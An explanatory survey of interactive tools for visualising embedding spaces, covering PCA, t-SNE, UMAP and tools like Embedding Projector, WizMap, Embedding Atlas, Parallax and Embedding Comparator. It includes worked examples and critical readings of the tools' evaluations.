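# Interactive tools for exploring embedding spaces, and the limits of attribute vectors

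## Embeddings, latent spaces and the maps drawn of them

An embedding is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a machine-learning model assigns to an item such as a word, an image or a document. Items that the model treats as similar get vectors that are close together. The vectors all lie in one *embedding space*, which usually has tens or hundreds of dimensions. People who build or use these models often want to know what the vectors encode. They can't see a space of 300 dimensions, so they draw flat maps of it and explore them with interactive software.

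Embeddings come from language processing. They are useful there because a computer can calculate the distance between two vectors much more easily than it can work out from the letters of two words how close their meanings are, according to *VA + Embeddings STAR* (Huang, Witschard and colleagues, 2023), a survey of visual tools that use embeddings. Researchers later applied them to networks, images and other data that are hard to calculate with directly. A longer vector can represent more relations among the items but takes more memory and computing time.

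### Word vectors

A training program such as word2vec or GloVe gathers statistics from a large body of text on which words occur near each other. It then fits a vector of typically 50 to 300 numbers to each word so that the vectors preserve those statistics. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Liu, Jun and colleagues (2019) point out in *Latent Space Cartography* that this mixes several kinds of similarity: "run" and "running" share a root, "large" and "big" share a meaning, and "coffee" and "cup" belong to the same scene. The closeness of two vectors alone does not show which kind of similarity the words have.

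Four invented words in two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity to "coffee" | Straight-line distance from "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (3, 4) | 1.00 | 0 |
| tea | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| espresso | (6, 8) | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| car | (4, −3) | 0.00 | 7.07 |

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths: cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). For coffee and tea this gives (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. The *nearest neighbour* of an item is the other item that scores best on the measure the user has chosen. For "coffee", this is "espresso" by cosine similarity but "tea" by straight-line distance.

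A *centroid* is the average of several vectors, taken coordinate by coordinate. The centroid of coffee, tea and espresso is (4.33, 5), and no word has that vector. Training assigned vectors to words but produced no way to convert an arbitrary vector back into a word, so a user can only look up the computed point's nearest neighbour, here "coffee" at a distance of 1.67. Likewise, king − man + woman, the best-known sum in the field, gives a point near the vector for "queen". The lookup returns a word even when none is close, so the distance is worth reading along with the word.

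### Autoencoders and their latent spaces

Generative models remove this restriction. An *autoencoder* consists of two neural networks trained together: an *encoder*, which turns an item into a vector, and a *decoder*, which turns the vector back into an item. The embedding space between them is the *latent space*. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) compares this structure to an hourglass. The middle layer has too few units for the networks to copy the input through, so they must learn a compact description of it.

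An ordinary autoencoder has a weakness for anyone who wants to explore it. Its decoder has only ever worked on the points that the encoder produced, and the space between those points may decode to nothing sensible. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, deals with this by adding noise. For each item x the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every coordinate. The program draws a random vector ε from a standard normal distribution and hands the decoder the point z = μ + σε (multiplied coordinate by coordinate). Training maximises

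E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation is high when the decoder rebuilds x well. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it penalises the encoder when its output q(z | x) departs from p(z), a fixed round cloud of points centred on the origin. Together, the two terms spread the items fairly evenly over the cloud, with fewer holes between them. Without the noise and the penalty, the VAE would be an ordinary autoencoder.

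A user can decode the midpoint between two faces in a VAE's latent space into a third face, which may resemble no photograph in the training data. With the midpoint between two words in a word embedding, the user can only look up the nearest words.

### Why the axes have no meaning of their own

The individual axes of an embedding typically have no meaning, unlike the columns in a table of patients, where one might hold age and another blood pressure. In *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) identify this as the main difference between embeddings and the data for which older visualisation software was built.

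The reason is a symmetry, which Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, set out for the VAE. Take a trained encoder Enc and decoder Dec, and any rotation matrix U. Build a new pair that rotates after encoding and undoes the rotation before decoding:

Enc′(x) = U Enc(x) and Dec′(z) = Dec(Uᵀz).

Because UᵀU is the identity, Dec′(Enc′(x)) = Dec(UᵀU Enc(x)) = Dec(Enc(x)), so every reconstruction stays the same. The cloud p(z) is round, so the rotation changes neither it nor the penalty. The two models therefore score equally on the training objective but give each item different coordinates.

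Rolínek and colleagues give an example with faces. Suppose an ideal latent space has three coordinates: head angle (a), skin brightness (s) and hair length (h). After one rotation, the first coordinate equals 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h. The space still holds the same information, but a user who moves a slider along that coordinate now turns the head, brightens the skin and lengthens the hair together.

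Word vectors have no decoder to adjust, but they can also be rotated without changing anything a user measures on them, because rotation preserves lengths, distances and cosines. A quarter turn of the four words above moves "coffee" to (−4, 3) and "tea" to (−3, 4), and their cosine is still 0.96.

In a VAE, however, the usual encoder breaks the symmetry by adding noise to each coordinate independently. "Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)", by Rolínek and colleagues, shows that this pushes the decoder towards giving separate coordinates effects at right angles to one another, at least locally. This explains why a single coordinate of some trained VAEs isolates something recognisable, such as the direction in which a face looks. The effect is accidental because VAE designers chose independent noise to make computation easier. A VAE can therefore have meaningful axes,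 but they are not guaranteed.

Rotating an embedding space preserves the relations among its points. The arrow from "man" to "woman" turns along with the words at its ends. This is why people look for meaning in the directions between items, and why the tools let them build an *attribute vector*, a single arrow meant to change one attribute of any item.

### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

To show any of this on a screen, software has to reduce hundreds of dimensions to two or three, producing a *projection*. Some papers, including *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), also call this projection an embedding. The tools mostly use three methods, which discard very different information.

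*Principal component analysis*, or PCA, finds the direction in which the items vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A PCA map plots each item by its position along two of these directions, usually the first two. An item x lands at y = W(x − m), where m is the centroid of all the items and W is a matrix with two rows. Because every item goes through the same W, PCA keeps straight lines straight, which is its main advantage. The points a + tv on a line land at W(a − m) + tWv, which is also a line, or a single point if Wv = 0. If the step from "king" to "queen" equals the step from "man" to "woman" in the full space, the two steps are parallel and equally long on the map.

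The converse fails because W discards everything perpendicular to the plane of the map. Two items that coincide on a PCA map can be far apart in the full space, and two arrows that look parallel may point in quite different directions in the dimensions the map omits. How much W discards depends on the data. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, each embedded in 768 dimensions. The first two components held 6.6% of the total variance, and the map was a blur. For a set of mouse brain cells, already reduced to 50 dimensions, the first two components held 49.1%, and the main cell classes stood out clearly.

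*t-SNE*, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced, gives up on distances and aims at neighbourhoods. For each item i it converts distances into probabilities that another item j is a neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), with the sum over all k other than i.

The program tunes σᵢ separately for each item so that every item has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, called the *perplexity*, which the user sets. It then averages p(j | i) with p(i | j) and rescales the result to get one affinity pᵢⱼ for each pair. On the map, it computes a matching affinity qᵢⱼ, proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), and moves the points until the divergence Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) stops falling. Separating two true neighbours makes this sum much larger. Pairs that are not neighbours have a pᵢⱼ close to zero and add almost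 nothing, so the sum hardly constrains the distance between clusters.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that the loss goes further. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance in the data leaves t-SNE's maps unchanged, because the factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of p(j | i) and cancels. When C is 100, for example, distances of 1 and 2 become 10.05 and 10.20, but t-SNE produces the same maps as before. For any data with well-separated clusters, there is thus another dataset with hardly any separation that yields an identical picture. Both datasets rank the distances in the same order, and t-SNE keeps little beyond that kind of information. A gap on the map is some evidence that a group exists, but its width is not a reliable measure of how distinct the group is.

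UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) builds a graph that links each item to its k nearest neighbours. It weights each link by exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ), where d is the distance to the neighbour, ρ the distance to the closest one, and σ a scale fitted to each item. It then lays the graph out as if the links were springs, while points picked at random push each other apart. A small k brings out fine detail but tends to break the map into many pieces, and raising k shows more of the broad layout while averaging the detail away. Neighbours pull on each other more strongly than in t-SNE, so the clusters are tighter. UMAP is popular partly because it is fast. McInnes and colleagues mapped three million word vectors in about 200 minutes, while t-SNE needed several days. They also acknowledge that the axes of a UMAP map have no specific meaning and that the method can find shapes in noise.

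Neither t-SNE nor UMAP has an equivalent of the matrix W. Both position each item through an optimisation that involves all the others, so items evenly spaced along a straight line in the embedding space may end up on a curve or split between separate clusters on the map. For anyone interested in directions, the decisive difference from PCA is that an arrow between two points on such a map doesn't keep its meaning when moved to a third point.

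De Bodt and colleagues measured the trade-off on four datasets. t-SNE preserved the largest share of each item's ten nearest neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling, an older method that tries to reproduce all distances, gave the best correlation between distances on the map and distances in the data. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove that for nearly all possible neighbour graphs, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart grows with the logarithm of the number of items. Two dimensions are therefore too few for almost any large collection, whatever the method. Even so, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 136 papers in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, report that analysts frequently infer relations between clusters from these maps.

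### What users do with a map

A printed map reflects one choice of what information to discard, and the reader cannot check whether a given cluster or gap comes from the data or from the method. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) stresses that even a second run of t-SNE or UMAP on the same data can give a different picture. Readers also cannot use a static picture to investigate what they see in it, such as why one item lies so far from the rest. Smilkov and colleagues interviewed engineers and researchers in their own organisation and found that they wanted to inspect the neighbours of particular items, to see the overall shape and its clusters, and to find meaningful directions. Most published pictures show only the overall shape and clusters, at best. But of the 122 visual tools and techniques that Huang and colleagues catalogued, 77 support some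 form of interaction.

The available actions differ in what they change. *Querying the map* changes nothing, since the user only searches for a label, filters by date or category, or clicks on an item to list its neighbours. If the tool computes that list from the full vectors, the list corrects some of the map's errors by including true neighbours that the map places far apart.

*Changing the projection* gives a new view of the same vectors. The user might plot the third and fourth principal components, switch from PCA to UMAP, raise the perplexity in t-SNE, or rerun the method on a single cluster. A pattern that appears in several of these views is more trustworthy than one that appears in only one.

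When a user reshapes the layout by dragging items together or sorting them into groups, the system recomputes the map to fit, in some designs by learning a new measure of distance. The new map reflects the user's judgement as well as the data, which is intended but also risky.

To *define a direction* in the embedding space itself, the user picks examples of two opposites, and the tool subtracts the centroid of one group from that of the other. The resulting vector can serve as an axis for arranging all the items. The user can also add it to an item that was not among the examples, then interpret the result by finding its nearest neighbours, for words, or by decoding it, for a VAE. Adding the vector to new items relies on the strong assumption that it has the same meaning everywhere in the space.

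## Searching, filtering and rearranging a fixed map

People often explore an embedding without changing its vectors, by looking up items, hiding some of them, or plotting the same vectors against other axes. The Embedding Projector, a web application that Smilkov and colleagues built at Google, offered all three operations in 2016. Most later tools extend one of these operations to larger collections or narrower questions.

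### Neighbour lists, subsets and custom axes

When a user clicks on a point in the Projector, a side panel lists the item's nearest neighbours with their distances, and the map highlights them. An engineer who has embedded songs can use this to check that the neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" include "Whole Lotta Love" and not "Let It Go". The program finds the neighbours in the full space, so highlighted points scattered across the map are a sign that the projection has separated items that are close together in that space.

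The user can select a group of points by clicking on an item (which selects its neighbours), by searching the labels, or by dragging out a sphere. A button then isolates the group and runs PCA or t-SNE on it alone. This can show more than zooming in, because the words in a cluster may hardly differ along the first components of the whole vocabulary, while PCA on the cluster alone finds the directions in which they vary most. The Projector can also save a view to a small file that includes the computed t-SNE coordinates, so a colleague who opens the file sees the same map instead of rerunning t-SNE and getting a different layout.

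To define a custom axis, the user types two searches, which may be regular expressions (patterns that can match many labels). The axis is the difference between the centroids of the two sets of matches. Smilkov and colleagues tried this on an embedding of phrases from emails and found a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases that end in a full stop and phrases that end in an exclamation mark. Final punctuation is easy to search for, but no fixed text pattern identifies an attribute like "polite". The user has to list examples of it by hand, and the axis then depends on that list.

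### Labels that change with the zoom level

With a million points on the screen, nobody can click on enough of them to learn what each region contains. Contour lines show only how densely the points lie, and Wang, Hohman and Chau (2023), in *WizMap*, cite a user study in which they kept people from exploring local detail. WizMap draws both points and contours and adds labels that, like those on a street map, become more specific as the user zooms in.

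To make the labels, WizMap starts from a finished projection, for example one from UMAP. It divides the map into four equal squares, divides each of these into four again, and continues down to small tiles. It then works back up, summarising each tile and merging four tiles into one at every step. For text, it joins all the documents in a tile into one long document and scores the words with a version of TF-IDF, a standard measure from text search. In its basic form the score is

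(occurrences of the word in the tile) × log(number of tiles / number of tiles that contain the word).

Suppose a map has 1,000 tiles. The word "translation" occurs 40 times in one tile and appears in only 10 tiles overall, so its score in that tile is 40 × ln(1000/10) = 184. "Model" occurs 100 times in the same tile but appears in 900 tiles, so its score is 100 × ln(1000/900) = 10.5. "Translation" is therefore the better label. For images, WizMap shows the items closest to the tile's centroid. Wang and colleagues summarised 1.8 million texts at three levels in about 55 seconds on a laptop.

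One of their demonstrations maps the abstracts of 63,000 papers on language processing. An animation by year shows research on grammar shrinking while question answering grows. Another demonstration overlays 1.8 million prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion on the 1.8 million images it made from them. A cluster about films is denser among the prompts than among the images, and the demonstration's imagined user guesses that the generator is poor at photorealistic faces. The map alone can't confirm this guess, because the difference in density could also come from UMAP or from the model that embedded the prompts and images. Looking at the images would settle the matter sooner.

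Both demonstrations follow invented users, and Wang and colleagues ran no user study. They acknowledge that the labels are sensitive to tile size. The tiles are squares on the flat map, so when UMAP puts unrelated items side by side, the label describes a group that doesn't exist in the full space.

Makers of such tools don't always warn users about this. MIT CSAIL's *What is Mantis?*, the guide to another map tool, sensibly advises users to "Read neighborhoods, not coordinates". But it also tells them that points close together on the map were close in the embedding space and that the shapes they see are structure in the data, neither of which is safe to assume of a two-dimensional map.

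### Filters that apply to every view

Users often have a table of facts about their items, such as dates, authors or prices, and want to know how these facts relate to the map. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool from Apple that shows the map next to charts of the columns and a table of the rows. When a user makes a selection in any of these views, the tool turns it into a condition in a database query and updates the other views to show which rows meet it.

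The main example is a collection of 196,630 wine reviews. The tool embeds the text of each review, projects the vectors with UMAP, and keeps country, province, grape variety, price and score as ordinary columns. Filtering for wines from the United States, France and Italy highlights 140,732 reviews on the map, though the screenshot's caption also includes a range of scores. The user can also drag a box over a heat map of price against score to select cheap wines with high scores, see where they lie on the map, and export them.

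In the paper's scenario, an analyst colours the points by country, notices clusters by region and supposes that wines from the same region taste alike. The guess is reasonable, but the embedding encodes what reviewers wrote, so reviewers who simply name the region or its usual grapes would produce similar clusters. Reading a few neighbouring reviews in a cluster would show whether they describe similar tastes or only mention the same region or grapes.

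A filter doesn't move any points, either. When the user hides everything but the Italian wines, they stay where UMAP positioned them in relation to all 196,630 reviews. To see how Italian wines differ among themselves, the user needs a new projection of only those rows, like the one the Embedding Projector makes of an isolated group. The user can get one by starting Embedding Atlas from the result of a database query, an option described in *Command Line Utility*, part of Apple's documentation for the tool.

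On synthetic data and an Apple M1 Pro computer, Embedding Atlas drew 60 frames per second for up to 4 million points and 25 per second for more than 10 million, so panning and zooming stay smooth on very large maps. Ren and colleagues did no user study, so it is unknown whether people learn more from maps of this size. Two of them compared the tool with five others, including the Embedding Projector, WizMap and Latent Scope. Latent Scope uses a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions) for search and clustering. None of the five offered all eight interactions on the checklist, but this result was almost certain from the start because the checklist consisted of Embedding Atlas's own features.

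Apple has since extended the tool, which now embeds audio as well as text and images and can export a finished map as a standalone web application. AI agents can operate it through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between language models and other software. They can run database queries, create charts, adjust the layout and take screenshots. Mantis has a comparable chat panel, which according to MIT CSAIL reads the data and controls the map. Apple also advises users to store the embeddings and map coordinates with their data, because the default embedding model may change and UMAP's results vary from run to run. Apple's *Overview* says that data loaded into the browser version never leave the user's machine. The command-line version can use an outside provider's embedding model, in which case the provider receives the text.

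### Plots that replace the map

A scatterplot of the whole collection is at the centre of all these tools. Heimerl and Gleicher (2018), in *Interactive Analysis of Word Vector Embeddings*, started instead from what people do with word vectors. They reviewed 111 papers and extracted seven tasks:

- ranking pairs of words by similarity
- viewing a word's neighbours
- selecting synonyms
- finding analogies
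- comparing averages of several words
- placing words on an axis between two opposites
- predicting which words occur together.

A map of the vocabulary helps little with most of these. Even when Heimerl and Gleicher mapped only a word's closest neighbours, they could not tell how much of the arrangement was noise. They therefore designed three plots, each showing one kind of relation accurately and leaving out the rest.

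The neighbour plot, which borrows from an earlier design called the *buddy plot*, places a word's nearest neighbours along a line at their exact cosine distances from the word. It doesn't show the distances between the neighbours. For "elephant" in an embedding of Wikipedia, all ten neighbours are words for animals, including the plural "elephants". A tooltip shows how tight the neighbourhood is compared with those of other words. This matters because even an isolated word has a nearest neighbour, which may be barely related to it.

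Stacking several of these lines shows how neighbourhoods differ. Each dot's colour shows the word's position on a reference line, so the colour changes smoothly along another line only if the words keep the same order. Heimerl and Gleicher stacked the neighbours of "broadcast" in embeddings of English books from successive decades. Almost all the neighbours from the 1920 embedding had gone by the 1930s, as the word's meaning moved from sowing seed to radio.

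They also used the plot to examine aunt − woman + man and aunt − sister + brother, two sums that ought to give "uncle". The nearest neighbour of both is "uncle". But the neighbours of aunt − sister + brother are mostly male relatives, like those of "uncle" itself, while the neighbours of aunt − woman + man include female relatives and general words such as "boy". A user who looked up only the nearest word would miss this difference.

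The *co-occurrence matrix* shows estimates of how strongly pairs of words occurred together in the training text. Programs such as GloVe fit a word vector and a context vector to every word, and people often discard the context vectors after training. The product of the word vector for "uncle" and the context vector for "duke" gives the estimate for that pair. The user picks the words for the rows, and the program picks the columns and shades each cell by strength. For the columns, it chooses the words whose strength varies most between the rows, because choosing by strength alone would fill the matrix with the most common words. In the Wikipedia embedding, noble titles co-occur more with "uncle", "aunt", "brother" and "sister" than with "man" and "woman". Heimerl and Gleicher suspect that articles about royal successions are the reason.

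A *concept axis plot* is a scatterplot in which the user defines each axis by two opposite words. Both axes can use the same pair of words with vectors from different embeddings. Heimerl and Gleicher plotted 483 animals between "food" and "pet", using vectors from English texts printed before 1700 for the horizontal axis and vectors from Wikipedia for the vertical axis. The animals' positions on the two axes agreed only weakly. "Rabbit" stood out because it was far closer to "pet" in Wikipedia than expected from its position in the old texts, which fits the change from eating rabbits to keeping them as pets.

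The three designs are most useful together, as a test of embedding stability shows. Heimerl and Gleicher trained GloVe on Wikipedia five times with identical settings. In four of the embeddings, aunt − sister + brother gave "uncle". In the other, the nearest word was "exciseable", followed by "zealously". The fault was visible in the co-occurrence matrix, where "aunt" had almost the same strength with every other word. On the axis from "uncle" to "aunt", the positions of 21 family words hardly correlated with their positions in one of the four working embeddings. Random variation in training can therefore distort individual words, and a user with only one embedding may mistake the result for a fact about the language.

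Two literary scholars and a language-processing researcher tried the designs in informal sessions. They found the designs easy to read after a short introduction, though one thought the stacked neighbour plots might be too complicated for people who aren't technically minded.

### Axes written as formulas

*Parallax* (Molino, Wang and Zhang, 2019) lets the user define an axis with a formula in which each word stands for its vector. The formula can be a single word, an average such as avg(he, him), or a longer expression. An item's coordinate on the axis is its similarity to the resulting vector. The user chooses the similarity measure, normally cosine.

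When the axes are avg(he, him) and avg(she, her), the professions "boss", "captain" and "commander" lie towards the male axis in vectors from Wikipedia, and "nurse", "dancer" and "maid" lie towards the female one. Two separate axes distinguish words that are equally close to "he" and "she" from words that are equally far from both. A single axis from "he" to "she" would put both kinds of word at the same spot in the middle.

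A formula can also remove part of a word's meaning. Parallax offers an operator that takes away from a vector a everything that points along another vector b:

a NOT b = a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b.

With the invented vectors tea = (4, 3) and coffee = (3, 4), a · b is 24 and ‖b‖² is 25, so "tea NOT coffee" is (4, 3) − 0.96 × (3, 4) = (1.12, −0.84). This vector is at right angles to "coffee". It also has a cosine of 1 with "car" at (4, −3), because in two dimensions only one line is at right angles to "coffee". Real embeddings have many more dimensions, so many more directions are at right angles to any given word. When Molino and colleagues used 50-dimensional vectors for the ambiguous word "suit", words about clothing were closest to "suit NOT lawsuit", and legal words were closest to "suit NOT dress".

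Filters control which items appear on the plot. Molino and colleagues used them to separate "google" from "microsoft", which are among each other's closest neighbours. They kept only words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.4 to both names and below 0.75 to the sum of their vectors. "YouTube" and "MySpace" then fell on the Google side, and "antitrust", "lawsuit" and "Xbox" on the Microsoft side. These differences were hard to see on a t-SNE map.

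The same axes can be used to compare two embeddings, even ones with different numbers of dimensions, as long as both contain the words in the formulas. Parallax draws each item as a line from its position in one embedding to its position in the other. For example, "chef" and "doctor" are closer to the male axis in vectors from Twitter than in vectors from Wikipedia.

Molino and colleagues tested the approach with twelve data scientists and machine-learning researchers. They saw either a plot with two words as its axes or a t-SNE map with the same two words highlighted. The pairs included "banana" and "strawberry", and "nerd" and "geek". For each pair, participants named five words that the two had in common, or five that were much closer to one than to the other. Two computational linguists had drawn up the correct answers. In half the questions, the plots showed numbers instead of words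 so that participants could not answer from general knowledge.

Participants were statistically significantly more accurate with the word axes (F(1, 91) = 46.1 in one analysis and 57.7 in another, both p < 0.001). They even did better with word axes and numbers than with a t-SNE map and readable words. Nine of the twelve participants preferred the word axes.

The task favoured this outcome because both kinds of question were about how similar various words are to two given words. The axes plot these similarities directly, whereas t-SNE does not preserve them. Two lists of words, each sorted by similarity to one of the given words, would have been harder to beat. The participants also read plots with ready-made axes, so the study does not show how well people write their own formulas.

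### Finding the items that differ most between two models

A user of Parallax has to know in advance which words to examine. For *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019) interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings. Eleven compared models by looking up the neighbours of particular items, and many worried that their choice of items was arbitrary or would look like cherry-picking. Several also distrusted t-SNE, and one had stopped using it because, with enough time, a user could get it to show whatever they wanted to see.

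The Embedding Comparator avoids the selection by scoring every item. For an item w it finds the k nearest neighbours in each model, N₁(w) and N₂(w), and computes

overlap(w) = |N₁(w) ∩ N₂(w)| / |N₁(w) ∪ N₂(w)|,

the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number of different items on the two lists together. This ratio, the *Jaccard similarity*, runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones.

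Suppose k is 5. In an embedding of old books, the neighbours of "mean" are "intend", "signify", "convey", "humble" and "base". In an embedding of recent books, they are "signify", "average", "convey", "median" and "imply". The lists share two words and contain eight distinct words in total, so the overlap is 2/8 = 0.25. In general, m shared neighbours give an overlap of m / (2k − m). With the tool's default of k = 50, a word that keeps half its neighbours scores only 25/75, or one third.

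The measure uses only the two lists of neighbours, so the models can have different numbers of dimensions, and rotating either embedding space doesn't change the result. The tool shows the items with the lowest overlap in one column and those with the highest in another, along with each item's shared and unshared neighbours.

In one case study, a researcher compared word vectors before and after further training on film reviews. "Bore" moved from near "carrying" to near "boring", and "generous" unexpectedly gained negative neighbours. The researcher searched the training data for the reason and found reviewers who wrote that they were being generous in giving a film two stars.

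Fifteen people then compared embeddings of English from 1800–1810 and 1990–2000, spending half the session with the tool and half with a programming notebook that contained code for maps and neighbour lists. They reported their first insight after an average of 1 minute 16 seconds with the tool and 8 minutes 13 seconds with the notebook, and they averaged 10.7 insights with the tool and 4.1 with the notebook. Boggust and colleagues counted an insight when a participant pointed out a meaningful similarity or difference, so the results measure how much people noticed and not directly how much they got right.

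Some low scores will be due to chance, as the five runs of GloVe show. Comparing two training runs on the same text gives a baseline for each word. A word's overlap is good evidence of a difference between the models or the data only if it falls clearly below that baseline.

Jaccard similarity also doesn't measure how far the lost neighbours have moved. *embComp* (Heimerl, Kralj and colleagues, 2019) adds a measure called *spread*. An item's spread is the worst rank in model B of any of its k nearest neighbours in model A. The two invented words below have the same overlap for k = 5 but very different spreads.

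| Word | Ranks in model B of its five nearest neighbours in model A | Overlap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean | 1, 3, 7, 60, 900 | 0.25 | 900 |
| large | 1, 4, 6, 7, 9 | 0.25 | 9 |

The neighbours of "large" have only changed places, whereas "mean" has lost some of its neighbours. Spread depends on the direction of the comparison, so embComp computes it from A to B and from B to A. The tool also plots the distances to the nearest neighbours and the local density around each item. To measure density, it averages the distance to the k-th neighbour over the whole embedding, then counts the items within that average distance of each item. Using each embedding's own average makes the counts comparable between embeddings of different scales.

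Heimerl and colleagues applied these measures to two embeddings of 5,402 authors of visualisation papers, built by node2vec and deepwalk from the same co-authorship records. Many authors had 9 to 15 of their 15 nearest neighbours in common across the two embeddings, but some had two or fewer. The authors in this second group had very few publications. Node2vec placed them together in a separate region, while deepwalk scattered them among unrelated authors. This difference is a practical reason to prefer one embedding to the other for software that recommends similar authors.

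The same comparison can test a map. Heimerl and colleagues compared a set of document vectors with its t-SNE projection, treating each as an embedding. Most documents kept their nearest neighbour, but some had few of the same neighbours in both embeddings, and t-SNE had placed some close neighbours far apart. A user can select the documents with low overlap to see which points on the map to distrust. A single quality score for the whole projection can't identify those points.

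Emblaze is a notebook widget, available on PyPI, for comparing embeddings. According to Wang and colleagues, it traces how points change position from one embedding to another. These movements are easy to follow by eye, but projecting the embeddings onto a flat map can create them, so large ones are worth checking against the neighbour lists.

### Cluster descriptions from language models

A user who has found an interesting cluster still has to work out what its members have in common. *LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5-mini, for this task. The user draws a loop around some points, and the model writes a short description of how they differ from the rest.

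Buchmüller and colleagues gave the model three kinds of input: summary statistics for the selected and unselected rows, a 20% sample of the rows, or the full table. The summary statistics worked best. They included averages, ranges and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With these, the model correctly reported that bank customers who opened a deposit had spent 537 seconds on the phone on average, against 223 for the others. With the sample, it missed the link between deposits and having no housing loan. For another cluster, it gave a wrong figure for the days since the last contact, and in one of three attempts it left out the account balance, which differed clearly between the groups. The full table was too long for the model in two of the four datasets. The model did not recognise that a mixed cluster of penguins contained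 several species, whichever input it was given.

The model's success with statistics is less impressive because the program had already computed the figures, and the model only had to choose among them and put them into words. All four datasets were also tables with named columns, such as flipper length. The coordinates of a learned embedding have no names, so to describe a cluster of documents, a model needs their text or metadata.

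Liu, North and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Explanations for Spatialized Document Layouts*, use GPT-4o to generate explanations from document summaries and information about the map, such as which clusters are nearby and whether a document lies alone or between two groups. Ten participants compared these explanations with ones from a model given only the content, and with lists of keywords. They ranked the explanations with map information first in 64 of 80 cases. These scored higher for usefulness and for making sense of an item's position, but not for clarity, relevance or detail. The ratings reflect perceived quality, and the study did not measure whether the explanations were accurate.

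The system also takes the map as given. On a t-SNE map of newsgroup posts, one post about car engines lay apart from the others. The model's explanation was that its subject differed from those of nearby posts on electronics and encryption. This is plausible, but the model would probably have produced an equally fluent explanation if t-SNE had isolated a post by accident.

Users can check such descriptions with the operations covered above, and claims about metadata are the easiest to check. If a description calls a cluster of wines mostly French, a linked chart shows the share of French wines inside and outside the selection. Users need both figures because the description may be equally true of the other wines.

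To test a claim about a cluster's content, the user can mix ten documents from the cluster with ten from elsewhere, hide where each came from, and mark those that fit the description. If nine from the cluster fit and only one of the others does, the description distinguishes the cluster. If eight of the others also fit, the description is accurate but of little use. Buchmüller and colleagues point to an earlier tool, Explain-and-Test, that automates a related check by training a classifier on the region and projecting the data again.

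Claims about a document's position on the map need checking against its nearest neighbours, computed from the full vectors. If a document appears to link two clusters but all its nearest neighbours belong to one of them, it probably doesn't link them. Numbers are also worth checking. An agent with access to Embedding Atlas can run database queries, so the user can ask for the query behind each figure and rerun it.

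## Rotating a projection and steering one while it is computed

A PCA map shows the items from only one angle. A *tour* shows many linear projections in smooth succession, so the cloud of points seems to rotate on the screen. Successive frames differ so little that a viewer can follow a point or a group from one view to the next. t-SNE and UMAP maps can't be rotated in this way, but a user can watch a t-SNE map as it is computed and intervene during the process.

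### Grand, guided and manual tours

*dtour* (2026), which introduces a browser-based tool of the same name, traces the idea to Asimov's *grand tour* of 1985, a random walk through all possible two-dimensional projections. A grand tour needs no instructions, but in a space of many dimensions most of the views show nothing informative. In 1995 Cook and colleagues described a *guided tour*, which replaces the random choice by selecting projections that score highly on some criterion, such as a hole in the middle of the cloud of points or the separation of labelled groups. In a *manual tour*, which Cook and Buja described in 1997, the user decides how much each dimension contributes to the view. This gives the user full control, but finding an informative view by hand takes a long time.

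dtour combines the three in one window, although it uses "guided tour" more loosely for any fixed loop of views. Small previews of selected views, the *keyframes*, surround a large scatterplot. The user can click on a preview, scroll along the path between keyframes, drag an axis, or let the view wander at random.

Each view is a matrix F with p rows and two columns, where p is the number of dimensions in the data. The columns are *orthonormal*, which means that each has length 1 and the two are at right angles. An item x lands on the screen at Fᵀx. To measure how far apart two views F and G are, dtour computes the 2 × 2 matrix FᵀG and its two singular values σ₁ and σ₂, which are the factors by which the matrix scales its two main directions. The distance is

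d(F, G) = √(τ₁² + τ₂²), with τᵢ = arccos σᵢ.

The *principal angles* τ₁ and τ₂ measure how far one plane tilts from the other. A view of components 1 and 2 shares one direction with a view of components 2 and 3, so one angle is 0, the other is π/2 (a right angle), and the distance is 1.57. It shares no direction with a view of components 3 and 4, so both angles are π/2 and the distance is 2.22. If G is F rotated on the screen, the distance is 0 because both views show the same plane.

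Between keyframes, dtour blends the matrices entry by entry along a Catmull–Rom spline, a smooth curve that passes through every keyframe. The blend uses four successive keyframes, P₀ to P₃, and halfway between P₁ and P₂ it equals (−P₀ + 9P₁ + 9P₂ − P₃) / 16. Including the outer two keyframes prevents a sudden change of direction as the tour passes each one.

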